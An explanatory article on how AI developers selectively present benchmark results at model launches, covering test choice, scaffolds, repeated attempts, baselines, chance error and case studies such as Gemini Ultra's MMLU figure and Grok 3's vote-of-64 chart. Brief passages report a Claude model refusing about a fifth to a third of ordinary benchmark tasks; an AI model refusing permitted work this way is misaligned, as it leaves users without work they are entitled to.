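# Selective reporting of benchmark and safety results in AI model launches

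## How a model launch presents test results, and where choice enters

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a table of test scores with it. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 198 multiple-choice science questions or a few hundred software bugs to fix. The score is normally the percentage of tasks the model gets right. People use these numbers to decide which company is ahead and which product to buy. But the company selling the model also picks the tests, runs many of them itself, and decides which results to publish. Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out. Outsiders find it hard to detect, in large part because it doesn't require any false numbers.

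### How a score reaches the public

Most readers see a model's test scores in the release announcement, the blog post or press release a developer publishes at launch. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that these announcements, rather than peer-reviewed papers, now largely define the state of the art. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is a fair example. It has nine tables of scores, with columns for an older OpenAI model and four rivals, and many footnotes on how OpenAI obtained the figures.

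The system card, which some developers call a model card, is a much longer document that reports a model's tests, including safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, on the company's internal use of the model, on biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, and on safeguards. Developers often give the details of their methods only in the card. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, has one table of 14 tests with a few lines of notes, and refers readers to the card for everything else.

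Test results also appear on outside leaderboards. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself, published its own ranking on the day GPT-6.2 came out. The research group Epoch AI runs some benchmarks with the same settings for every model and collects other results from official leaderboards and primary sources.

### One model, many true scores

Take an invented model, Heron, and an invented test of 200 programming tasks. Twenty of the tasks will not start on the developer's computers, so Heron fails them by default. Here is what the developer might find:

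| What the developer ran | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Released version, plain software, normal reasoning, one attempt | 124 of 200 | 62% |
| The same run, leaving out the 20 tasks that would not start | 124 of 180 | 69% |
| A version the developer never released, on all 200 tasks | 132 of 200 | 66% |
| Released version, with the developer's own software around it | 144 of 200 | 72% |
| The same, with the longest reasoning setting | 156 of 200 | 78% |
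| The same, with four attempts at each task, any success counting | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| The same, leaving out the 20 tasks | 170 of 180 | 94% |

Every line is accurate. "Heron scores 62%" and "Heron scores 94%" are both true, and a launch post has room for one of them.

Developers first choose which benchmarks to report, and they have dozens to pick from. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a 2024 essay by Chan, points out that OpenAI's post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, but presented this only as a suspicion.

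The next choice is which **subset of tasks** to count. Tasks that would not run can defensibly be left out or counted as failures, but Heron's score differs by seven points between the two policies. Rivals' scores can also involve exclusions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, it claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company noted that Fable's leaderboard result excludes nine tasks in which a fallback model had stepped in.

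A developer also has to decide which **checkpoint or variant** to test. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training, and a variant is any of several versions that the developer could test or release. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that hand some requests to an older model, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of approved users. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World reports, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3, because Fable hit a safety refusal in about a fifth of its trials. Anthropic's later table for Fable 5.2 has three rows, two on cybersecurity and one on protein design, in which the figure in the Fable column belongs to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic labels them, but a reader who skims the column will credit Fable with scores that its buyers cannot get.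 (Critics made a sharper complaint of this kind about Meta's Llama 4 in 2025.)

The **scaffold**, which many writers call a "harness", is the software that gives a model prompts, tools and repeated attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the choice of scaffold has the biggest effect on results in tests where a model acts over many steps. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, gives twelve scores for the model, from two scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. Astra reached 62.7% at best in the standard scaffold, which is the same minimal interface for every company's models. It reached 99.9% in the other, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories,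 and that run cost about $7,000 less.

ARC Prize treats the standard scaffold as the way to compare models on equal terms, and the other as a way to find out what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. Both questions are reasonable, and neither figure is the "real" one, but a figure meant for one question can mislead when someone uses it to answer the other.

**Test-time compute** is the computation a model spends on answering, through longer reasoning or more attempts. On ARC Prize's standard scaffold, changing only the effort setting moved Astra's score between 17.5% and 62.7%. More effort did not always help, since Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports a success rate for Astra of 88.0% with one try at each task and 99.2% with up to four. OpenAI's tables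 show each model's best result at any effort level, so a customer on a cheaper setting should expect worse results.

A score means little without a **baseline**, the rival model and its score. If a competitor gets 75% in its own scaffold but 68% in the plain one, Heron's 78% is a lead of three points or ten, depending on which score is the baseline. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. OpenAI had disclosed Astra's scaffold in a footnote, saying that it better matched real-world use, but the comparison was repeated without the footnote, including, as TNW admits, in TNW's own launch coverage.

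The **chart** is made after the numbers are in, but it can still change the impression they give. If the vertical axis starts at 70%, Heron's bar at 78% is 1.6 times as tall as a rival's at 75%. The choice of axes can also change which model looks best. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on score alone. On a plot of score against cost per task, OpenAI's models make up most of the frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost.

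Last, the developer can look at the finished result and decide **whether to publish it at all**.

### What counts as selective reporting

Whether an omission is selective depends on the developer's reason for it. Leaving out a test because the model did badly on it is selective reporting, but leaving one out because the test is broken is not. Several other problems get confused with selective reporting.

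Fabrication, which means reporting a number that no run produced, seems to be rare. Chan thought that specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct" even when the headline is misleading. Epoch AI compared eight developers' scores on one benchmark with its own runs and found no significant differences.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways it happens: a web crawl picks up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions; the developer fine-tunes the model on very similar exercises; or somebody adds the questions on purpose. The resulting score may be an accurate count of right answers, but it measures memory where the reader thinks it measures skill, even if the developer publishes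 every result.

Tuning a model to a test is less clear-cut. A developer who knows a benchmark's format can train for it without using any actual questions, a practice Baack and colleagues treat as related to contamination but milder. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* describes the resulting models as good test-takers that are no more accurate overall. Tuning becomes selective reporting when a developer tunes many versions and reports only the one that scores best.

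Developers have good reason to stop reporting some tests. Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer separate them. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host says most benchmarks have only months before this happens. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, called the test saturated and said it planned to stop reporting it. Because Anthropic announced this in advance and the score was strong, the decision is hard to read as concealment. When a developer drops a test without explanation, outsiders have much less evidence for judging why.

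### The missing denominator

Outsiders see the results a developer published but not the list of tests it ran. They therefore cannot work out what fraction of the results was published, or whether the rest looked different.

Choosing which results to publish can make a model look better than an equally good rival. Suppose two models are equally good, so that each has a 50% chance of winning any given benchmark. If the developer of one runs ten benchmarks and publishes all ten, its model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning them all, so a table of ten wins would be strong evidence that the model is better. If the developer instead runs twenty and publishes ten, it can show an identical table whenever its model wins at least ten of the twenty, which happens about 59% of the time. The true effect is probably smaller because real benchmark results are not independent, since a model that is good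 at one coding test tends to be good at the next. But readers cannot correct for the effect without knowing how many benchmarks the developer ran.

Baack and colleagues consider it unlikely that the benchmarks developers highlight are all the ones they ran internally, and call them a "curated subset". Developers do publish some results where a competitor wins, though. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra include Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, where Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Anthropic published a business-workflow test on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat its own Fable 5.2 by 2.5 points. These results are evidence against the view that developers hide every loss, but weaker evidence of general candour, because hiding a poor result on a famous test gains little when outsiders can run the test themselves. A full list of tests would help most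 for internal ones, which nobody else can run. Economists have long modelled what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds information, and readers of launch results face the same question.

### How much of a score is luck

Some differences between scores are too small to mean anything, whoever chose them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the idea that the questions in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. Where every answer is either right or wrong, it is

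SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For a model that gets 85% of them right, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 0.025, which is 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either side, so the result is compatible with an underlying ability anywhere from about 80% to 90%.

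The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both carry error. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points, and the gap must be roughly seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. When both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends the more precise method of comparing their results question by question, which partly cancels the luck of drawing easy or hard questions. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed falls from seven points to five. A reader who has only the two published percentages cannot use this method, because it requires the results for each question.

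In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%. The test has 198 questions, so the gap is one or two answers. When Epoch AI ran a single model on the same test with various prompts and settings, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and even that spread was not statistically significant.

The formula can also make a test result look more precise than it is, because it assumes that questions are independent, and some benchmarks include several questions about the same passage. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, a reading test, the standard error was three times as large. The formula does not cover the differences in the Heron table, which come from decisions. But chance and decisions can combine. A model often answers the same question differently on different tries, so a developer can gain a consistent advantage from chance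 by repeating a test and publishing the best run.

### Three questions about any published score

A reported number is accurate if someone who repeats the test under the stated conditions would get the same figure, within chance error. Inaccurate numbers can be honest mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding that it had misconfigured the test. TNW also cites a finding by the magazine *Fortune* that five figures in the Astra announcement changed after publication. One of them, the rate at which the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

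An accurate score may belong to a version, scaffold or reasoning setting that customers do not get. OpenAI warns that its GPT scores come from a research environment or the developer interface, and that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently. Sometimes the difference is larger. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators who ran Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks and that its safeguards switched to an older model partway through.

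Outsiders can check a published score by rerunning the test, and can check the product by buying access to it. To check whether the published results resemble the ones left out, they would need the developer's own list of what it ran.

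## Which benchmarks developers showed in 139 launches of 2025

Outsiders can see the benchmarks in a developer's announcements but not its full list of tests. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 AI models released in 2025. Almost two thirds of these benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. This is roughly what we would expect if every company showed the tests on which its models did well, but there could also be more innocent reasons.

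### How the count worked

The Benchmarking-Cultures-25 dataset covers 11 developers, of which seven are Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Baack and colleagues chose them for their results on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and for their place among the "notable models" in a Stanford University report. Of the 139 models, 94 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. Another 10 are fully open-source, and 35 are closed.

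The team extracted the benchmarks by hand from the main announcement of each release. Of the 139 releases, 27 highlighted no benchmarks and 112 highlighted at least one. The team counted different ways of scoring the same test as one benchmark unless the logic of the test changed. In the analysis, they counted different sizes of the same model as one release, because some developers publish many sizes and others publish one.

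Baack and colleagues then sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories according to what each benchmark's creators said it measured, which let them compare that description with the label a developer gave the benchmark at launch. One author did the sorting and the others reviewed it, so there is no figure for how often two people sorting independently would have agreed.

They left out system cards, technical documentation and research papers because they wanted to study how developers advertise models to the public. That is sensible for their purpose, but it matters a lot for the question of selective reporting, because a benchmark missing from an announcement may be in the system card. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives an example from the card for Fable 5.2. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project,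 the model's maximum effort setting cost $44.70 per task on average and scored lower than a cheaper setting. Anthropic published this unflattering result in the system card, so a count of announcements would not include it.

### How little the announcements overlap

The spread of benchmarks across developers looks like this (the counts follow from the study's percentages):

| Developers that highlighted the benchmark | Benchmarks | Share of 231 |
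|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 or more | 17 | 7.4% |

Only 17 benchmarks appeared in releases from more than half of the developers. Of the 146 benchmarks in the top row, each used by only one developer, 89 (38.5% of the whole set) appeared in a single release and the other 57 appeared in more than one.

The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common, a translated general-knowledge test called MMMLU, appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. These percentages fit a total of 94 releases rather than 139 or 112, presumably because model sizes were merged, so 46.8% is probably 44 of 94 releases. With that total, the chance that two randomly chosen launches both show AIME 2025 is about 22%, and the chance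 that both show MMMLU is about 6%.

A plain count of releases favours the tests of whichever company launches most often, so the study also ranks benchmarks by a popularity score:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A test shown in 20 releases by one developer scores √20, or about 4.5. A test shown in 10 releases by eight developers scores √80, or about 8.9. AIME 2025 still ranks first on this measure, followed by GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability.

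Developers may present the same benchmark as a test of different things. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and Alibaba once listed it under "text". xAI first called it a coding test and later used it as evidence of "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A customer who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores could therefore be comparing a programming test with a science test.

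### Why fragmentation does not prove selection

Suppose two developers each run the same 20 tests and publish the five on which their own model did best. If the two models' strengths are unrelated, the published tables will share 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 tests on average. The average is also 1.25 if both developers pick their five tests before running any and their picks are unrelated. The average overlap is therefore the same in these two cases, even though the developers hid bad results only in the first.

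The reverse can happen too. Two developers that publish the same five famous tests, and bury the same fifteen embarrassing ones, would overlap perfectly.

The dataset records which benchmarks each developer highlighted and what the developer called them, but not the scores, so it can't show by itself whether a developer omitted a benchmark because of a bad result. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work as "flexible narrative devices". The labelling of LiveCodeBench supports this conclusion, but a company can build a sales pitch around the tests its customers care about without hiding a bad score.

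Fragmentation makes selective reporting hard to detect. If every launch included the same 15 tests, readers would notice a missing one. But the most popular test of the year was missing from more than half of launches, so readers can infer very little from its absence in any one of them.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The simplest alternative explanation is that many of the tests were new. About 65 of the benchmarks (28.1%) came out during 2025, including all 12 tests of planning over many steps, so developers could not have used them in launches before their release. A related explanation is that developers write their own tests, which rivals have little reason to adopt. By the study's count, developers wholly or partly created 36 benchmarks that they then used on their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

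These two explanations cannot account for all 146 single-developer benchmarks. About 19 of the 36 home-made tests were also new in 2025, so the two groups together contain about 82 benchmarks. Even if all 82 had appeared in only one developer's announcements, about 64 would remain unexplained. The actual number is higher because some new tests spread quickly among developers. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, was the ninth most popular benchmark of the year.

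Saturation explains some of the rest. MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, ranked 35th among closed models in 2025 but sixth among open-weight models and first among fully open-source ones. The strongest models had probably saturated it, while weaker ones had not. Newer tests are becoming saturated too. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra saturates two of them, scoring 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Because the leading developers tend to reach the top of a test at around the same time, saturation better explains why tables change from year to year than why two tables from the same month differ. Readers can check for saturation fairly easily from the last published score, as with Anthropic and GPQA Diamond.

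Developers might also avoid tests with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted directly with published evidence. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the announcements that mention the test came after that report. Reported errors do not seem to have put developers off much, at least in this case. (OpenAI did later stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that was the fourth most popular test among closed models in 2025.)

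Differences between products probably account for a good deal more. The 139 releases include models that produce images, audio or video, and mathematics benchmarks don't apply to a video generator. Among closed models, 23.7% of benchmarks appeared in just one release, compared with 39.3% among open-weight models. Closed releases repeated benchmarks more often even though there were far fewer of them, which gave each benchmark fewer chances to appear twice. That would make sense if the closed models were more alike as products. A cleaner comparison would include only general-purpose chatbots.

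Developers may show different benchmarks because they have different customers, and this explanation is the hardest to separate from selective reporting. MMMU, a test that combines text with images, ranked second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench ranked first for open-weight models and 14th for closed ones. Developers in these groups may well have different customers, but a company that sells mainly to programmers will also train its models hard on programming and do well on the coding tests it shows. Its table will look the same as if it had run every test and reported only the ones it did well on. An announcement contains no evidence of whether the company would still have shown the coding tests if its model had done badly on them.

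### A direct test of strategic reporting

Researchers could look at how models do on the tests that their developers don't show. Epoch AI's collection of results includes many such scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this collection to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the project and is one of the developers in question.

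Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

Here C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 2 and the model's ability is half a unit above the difficulty, it should score about 73%.

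A fitting program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real scores. The models need not all have taken the same tests, just as two students who sat different exams can be compared if enough other students sat both. Dropping models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A complete grid would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of it is empty.

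An appendix uses the scale to look for strategic reporting. It compares models' estimated ability on benchmarks that developers report, which it treats as "optimized-for", with their estimated ability on benchmarks that developers do not report. If developers were hiding bad results, or training narrowly for the tests they publish, estimated ability should be higher on the reported benchmarks. The comparison found no significant difference.

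This is better evidence than a count of benchmarks because it uses scores, some of them from outsiders with no stake in the launch. But "optimized-for" is a loose label for a reported test. A developer can train hard for a test, do badly anyway and leave it out, which puts a test it optimized for in the unreported group. It can also report a famous test that it never trained for. Both errors make the two groups more alike, so a real difference is harder to find.

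How much the null result is worth depends on how small a difference the test could have detected. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units of ability a year, and that the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other. An unearned boost of 0.1 units, or roughly two months of progress, would therefore be enough to change the order at the top. The average model in the data has only 7.4 scores. Suppose that half of them are on reported benchmarks, and that each score pins down ability with a typical error of 0.2 units (an invented figure, for illustration). For one model, the standard error of the difference between the two halves is then

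0.2 × √(1/3.7 + 1/3.7) ≈ 0.15

and the boost would have to reach about 0.29 units to stand out from chance. Averaging over many models helps, though by less than the number of models suggests, because the same 38 benchmarks keep recurring. If a few of the reported benchmarks happen to be unusual, they affect every model at once. The result counts against a large boost across the whole industry, but probably not against one worth a month or two of progress.

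The test would miss some kinds of selection even with far more data. If every model's score on a benchmark is too high by a similar amount, the formula treats the benchmark as easier, which changes D_b but not the estimated abilities. The test could also miss a developer that picks its best variant or most favourable scaffold on every benchmark, because wherever the data came from the developer, its scores would be too high on reported and unreported benchmarks alike.

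The comparison also can't easily detect selection that differs between companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google more for tasks with images. If each company then showed mainly the tests that suited it, both would look better than they should. But the comparison sorts benchmarks into the same two groups for every company, so one company's gains largely cancel the other's losses.

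The biggest gap is that Epoch AI's collection contains only public scores, so the test cannot cover internal results that a developer never published.

### Three launches in late 2026

The popular tests have changed quickly since 2025. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Because all three came out within three weeks, the age of the tests can explain little of the difference between the launches.

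The table below lists the tests that Newsroom America names in its account of OpenAI's launch and the tests that Franzen names or describes from Anthropic's launch. The last column gives the scores for Gemini 4 Carbon that Franzen quotes from Anthropic's table. A dash means only that these accounts do not mention the test or score.

| Test | Subject | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, as shown by Anthropic |
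|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes fit to merge | Yes | Yes | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | – | Yes | 61.2% |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | – | Yes | – |
| CyScenarioBench | Cybersecurity | – | Yes | – |
| Business automation test | Office workflows | – | Yes | 53.9% |
| Protein-design test | Biology | – | Yes | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Multistep professional work | Yes | – | – |
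| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks | Yes | – | – |
| Vals Science Index | Biological data and experiments | Yes | – | – |
| LifeVal | – | Yes | – | – |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Legal assignments | Yes | – | – |

Of the 11 tests, only FrontierCode 2.0 is known to appear in both launches. The overlap could be larger, because Franzen identifies only six of the 14 tests in Anthropic's table. None of the 11 was among the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025.

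The two companies also use the shared test to make different points. Anthropic's table shows Fable 5.2 ahead of its rivals, with 49.1%. OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's description of its launch, uses the test to show that GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

There is no equivalent list for Google. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the company's own summary, claims state-of-the-art cybersecurity and "long horizon capabilities", meaning long tasks with many steps, but names no test. Counting the tests shared by all three launches would require Google's benchmark results as well. There is an innocent explanation for the missing Carbon scores in several rows of Anthropic's table. Google made the model generally available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), a day after Anthropic's launch, so Anthropic probably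 had few ways to fill the gaps except by copying scores that others had published.

The customer explanation fits these launches quite well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as "a new standard for professional work", and its tests include legal assignments and professional tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is about "daunting technical challenges", and its tests lean towards software, security and biology. Anthropic also lists feats from before the release, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such a feat can impress more than a benchmark score, but a list of successes doesn't show how many other projects the testers tried.

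One of the new Claude models leads in 13 of the 15 rows of Anthropic's table, which could reflect a better model, a favorable choice of tests, or both. But Fable 5.2 came first in the Artificial Analysis ranking, which uses the same tests for every company's models. Anthropic's choice of tests therefore didn't create the overall lead, though it may have made the lead look broader than it is.

The same outside results allow a rough check on OpenAI. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 and on its tests of 3D design and robotics. It ranked Astra second to Fable 5.2 on physics reasoning, factual knowledge, and a harder version of Humanity's Last Exam. Of these six results, Newsroom America's account of the launch mentions only the first place on Terminal-Bench-Science. This is weak evidence of selective reporting, because a result picked at random from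 the six would be a win half the time.

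## Comparison tables: which rivals, under which settings

Two scores in the same row of a table can come from quite different tests. The developer of a new model chooses which rivals to include, and whether to test them itself or copy their scores from elsewhere. The table can rank the models in the wrong order even if every score is accurate.

### Gemini Ultra's 32 answers

In December 2023 Google claimed that its new model, Gemini Ultra, was the first to beat human experts on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with questions from 57 subjects. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported a score of 90.0%. Google's product page compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, the previous best.

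The two models had taken the test under different rules. GPT-4's score was "5-shot", meaning the testers put five answered example questions in front of each real question. Gemini Ultra answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the testers took the most common one. Otherwise they used the answer the model gave without writing out any reasoning. They set the required level of agreement using a separate batch of questions.

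The technical report, the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), has the figures for a fairer comparison:

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then an answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer, without written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| The same, with Google's fallback rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra leads only in the last of the four rows. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so by Miller's formula the standard error of a difference is only about 0.4 points. The second row is a tie, and the gaps in the other three are too large to be due to chance. The claim that Ultra outperforms human experts also depends on the last row. The MMLU paper estimated expert performance at 89.8%, and Ultra's unrounded 90.04% is higher by about one standard error of its own score.

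Google's rule for filling in the GPT-4 column was defensible. It used published scores and measured GPT-4 itself only where there were none. For MMLU, the table gave OpenAI's published score of 86.4%, with a note that the prompting techniques differed. Google had also measured GPT-4 at 87.3% with 32 answers per question, but using that figure would have cut Gemini Ultra's lead only from 3.6 points to 2.7. The mismatch on the product page therefore matters less than Google's choice to fall back on a single answer when too few of the 32 agreed. Gemini Ultra would not have led without that fallback rule.

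Other rows of the report have similar problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the text gives 94.4% for Gemini Ultra and a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique", but the table lists a majority vote over 32 answers for Gemini and extra training plus five worked examples for GPT-4. Google made a fairer comparison on the image test MMMU. Its launch post and product page both used Gemini's single-attempt score of 59.4%, which matched GPT-4's conditions, instead of the 62.4% from a vote over 32 answers. The product page also included a clear loss to GPT-4 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, where Gemini scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

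The 90.0% figure is harder to defend as a description of the product. In *Gemini 1.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that the MMLU lead depended on the sampling method, and wondered when users would be able to turn on such a method themselves. In December 2023 they couldn't use Gemini Ultra at all, because Google didn't plan to release it widely until the following year.

### Grok 3 and a vote among 64 answers

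xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went a step further in February 2025 by leaving the matching figure for its rival off the chart. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, the school mathematics competition, at its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The abbreviation stands for "consensus at 64". The model tries each problem 64 times, and its most common answer becomes its official one.

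Voting across repeated tries helps when a model's mistakes are spread over different answers. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of tries and gives each of four wrong answers on 15%. The right answer then wins a vote of 64 tries about 99% of the time. If the model still solves the problem on 40% of tries but gives one wrong answer on half of them, the right answer wins only about one vote in five, which is worse than a single try. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so many different wrong answers are possible.

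A vote is also more useful in practice than the "any success counting" method in the Heron example, because votes can be counted without knowing the right answer. A company could build voting into a product, using about 64 times the computation.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the scores for both methods:

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
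|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort | 86.6% | Not on xAI's chart |

In the single-attempt column, the only one with scores for all three models, OpenAI's o3-mini leads. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and about 9 to Grok 3 mini's, which reversed their order, so o3-mini's missing voting score can't be guessed from its single-attempt score. If voting had helped o3-mini as much as it helped Grok 3 mini, it would have scored about 95% and beaten both Grok models.

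An OpenAI employee pointed out the mismatch on X. Igor Babushkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by Kowatek. TechCrunch added that OpenAI's charts compared only its own models. Babushkin's complaint about OpenAI may be fair, but a lopsided chart of only OpenAI's models can't make them look better than a competitor's, and his reply doesn't explain why xAI left out o3-mini's majority-vote score.

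The corrected ranking is also uncertain. AIME 2025 has 30 problems across its two papers, so the 9-point gap between o3-mini and Grok 3 on one attempt is about three problems. With 30 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores in this range is up to about ten points. The single-attempt scores are good evidence that xAI's chart did not establish a lead, but they only weakly support the claim that OpenAI had one.

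### How often developers rerun their rivals

Google and xAI could have avoided these problems by running every model under the same conditions. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) looks at how often developers do this in the technical reports of open-weight models. In 8 of 40 reports, the developers reran all the rival models under one setup. In 22, some or all of the rivals' scores came from other reports. Only 8 included any third-party evaluation.

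The sample came from the Hugging Face transformers library, a widely used collection of code for running language models. In November 2026 the library held 171 architectures of the relevant kind, and the documentation for 91 of them linked to a paper. Türkoğlu removed duplicates, papers from before 2020, papers about a single component and papers that didn't name the model, which left 64 eligible reports. Türkoğlu then drew the 40 at random from these, keeping each period roughly in proportion.

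Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each read every report under the same instructions and had to give a word-for-word quote and a page number for every answer. A script then checked that the quotes appeared in the reports. When the models' answers differed, a third model, Grok 4.7, decided. The script catches invented quotes but not misread ones, and no human has checked the results.

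The sample covers 40 of the 64 reports, so sampling adds little uncertainty, and classifying the reports adds more. The first two models' answers differed for six of the 40 reports on whether the developer had rerun its rivals, which is a lot relative to the count of eight. Their agreement was still well above chance, with a kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Developers look better in the detailed results than in the "8 of 40" figure alone. They reran every rival model in those eight reports, some in another 20, and none in two. The remaining ten reports are coded "NR", presumably for "not reported". Half of the reports therefore had tables that mixed fresh runs with copied scores. Such a table may be harder to use than one with only copied scores, unless the developer marks which scores are which.

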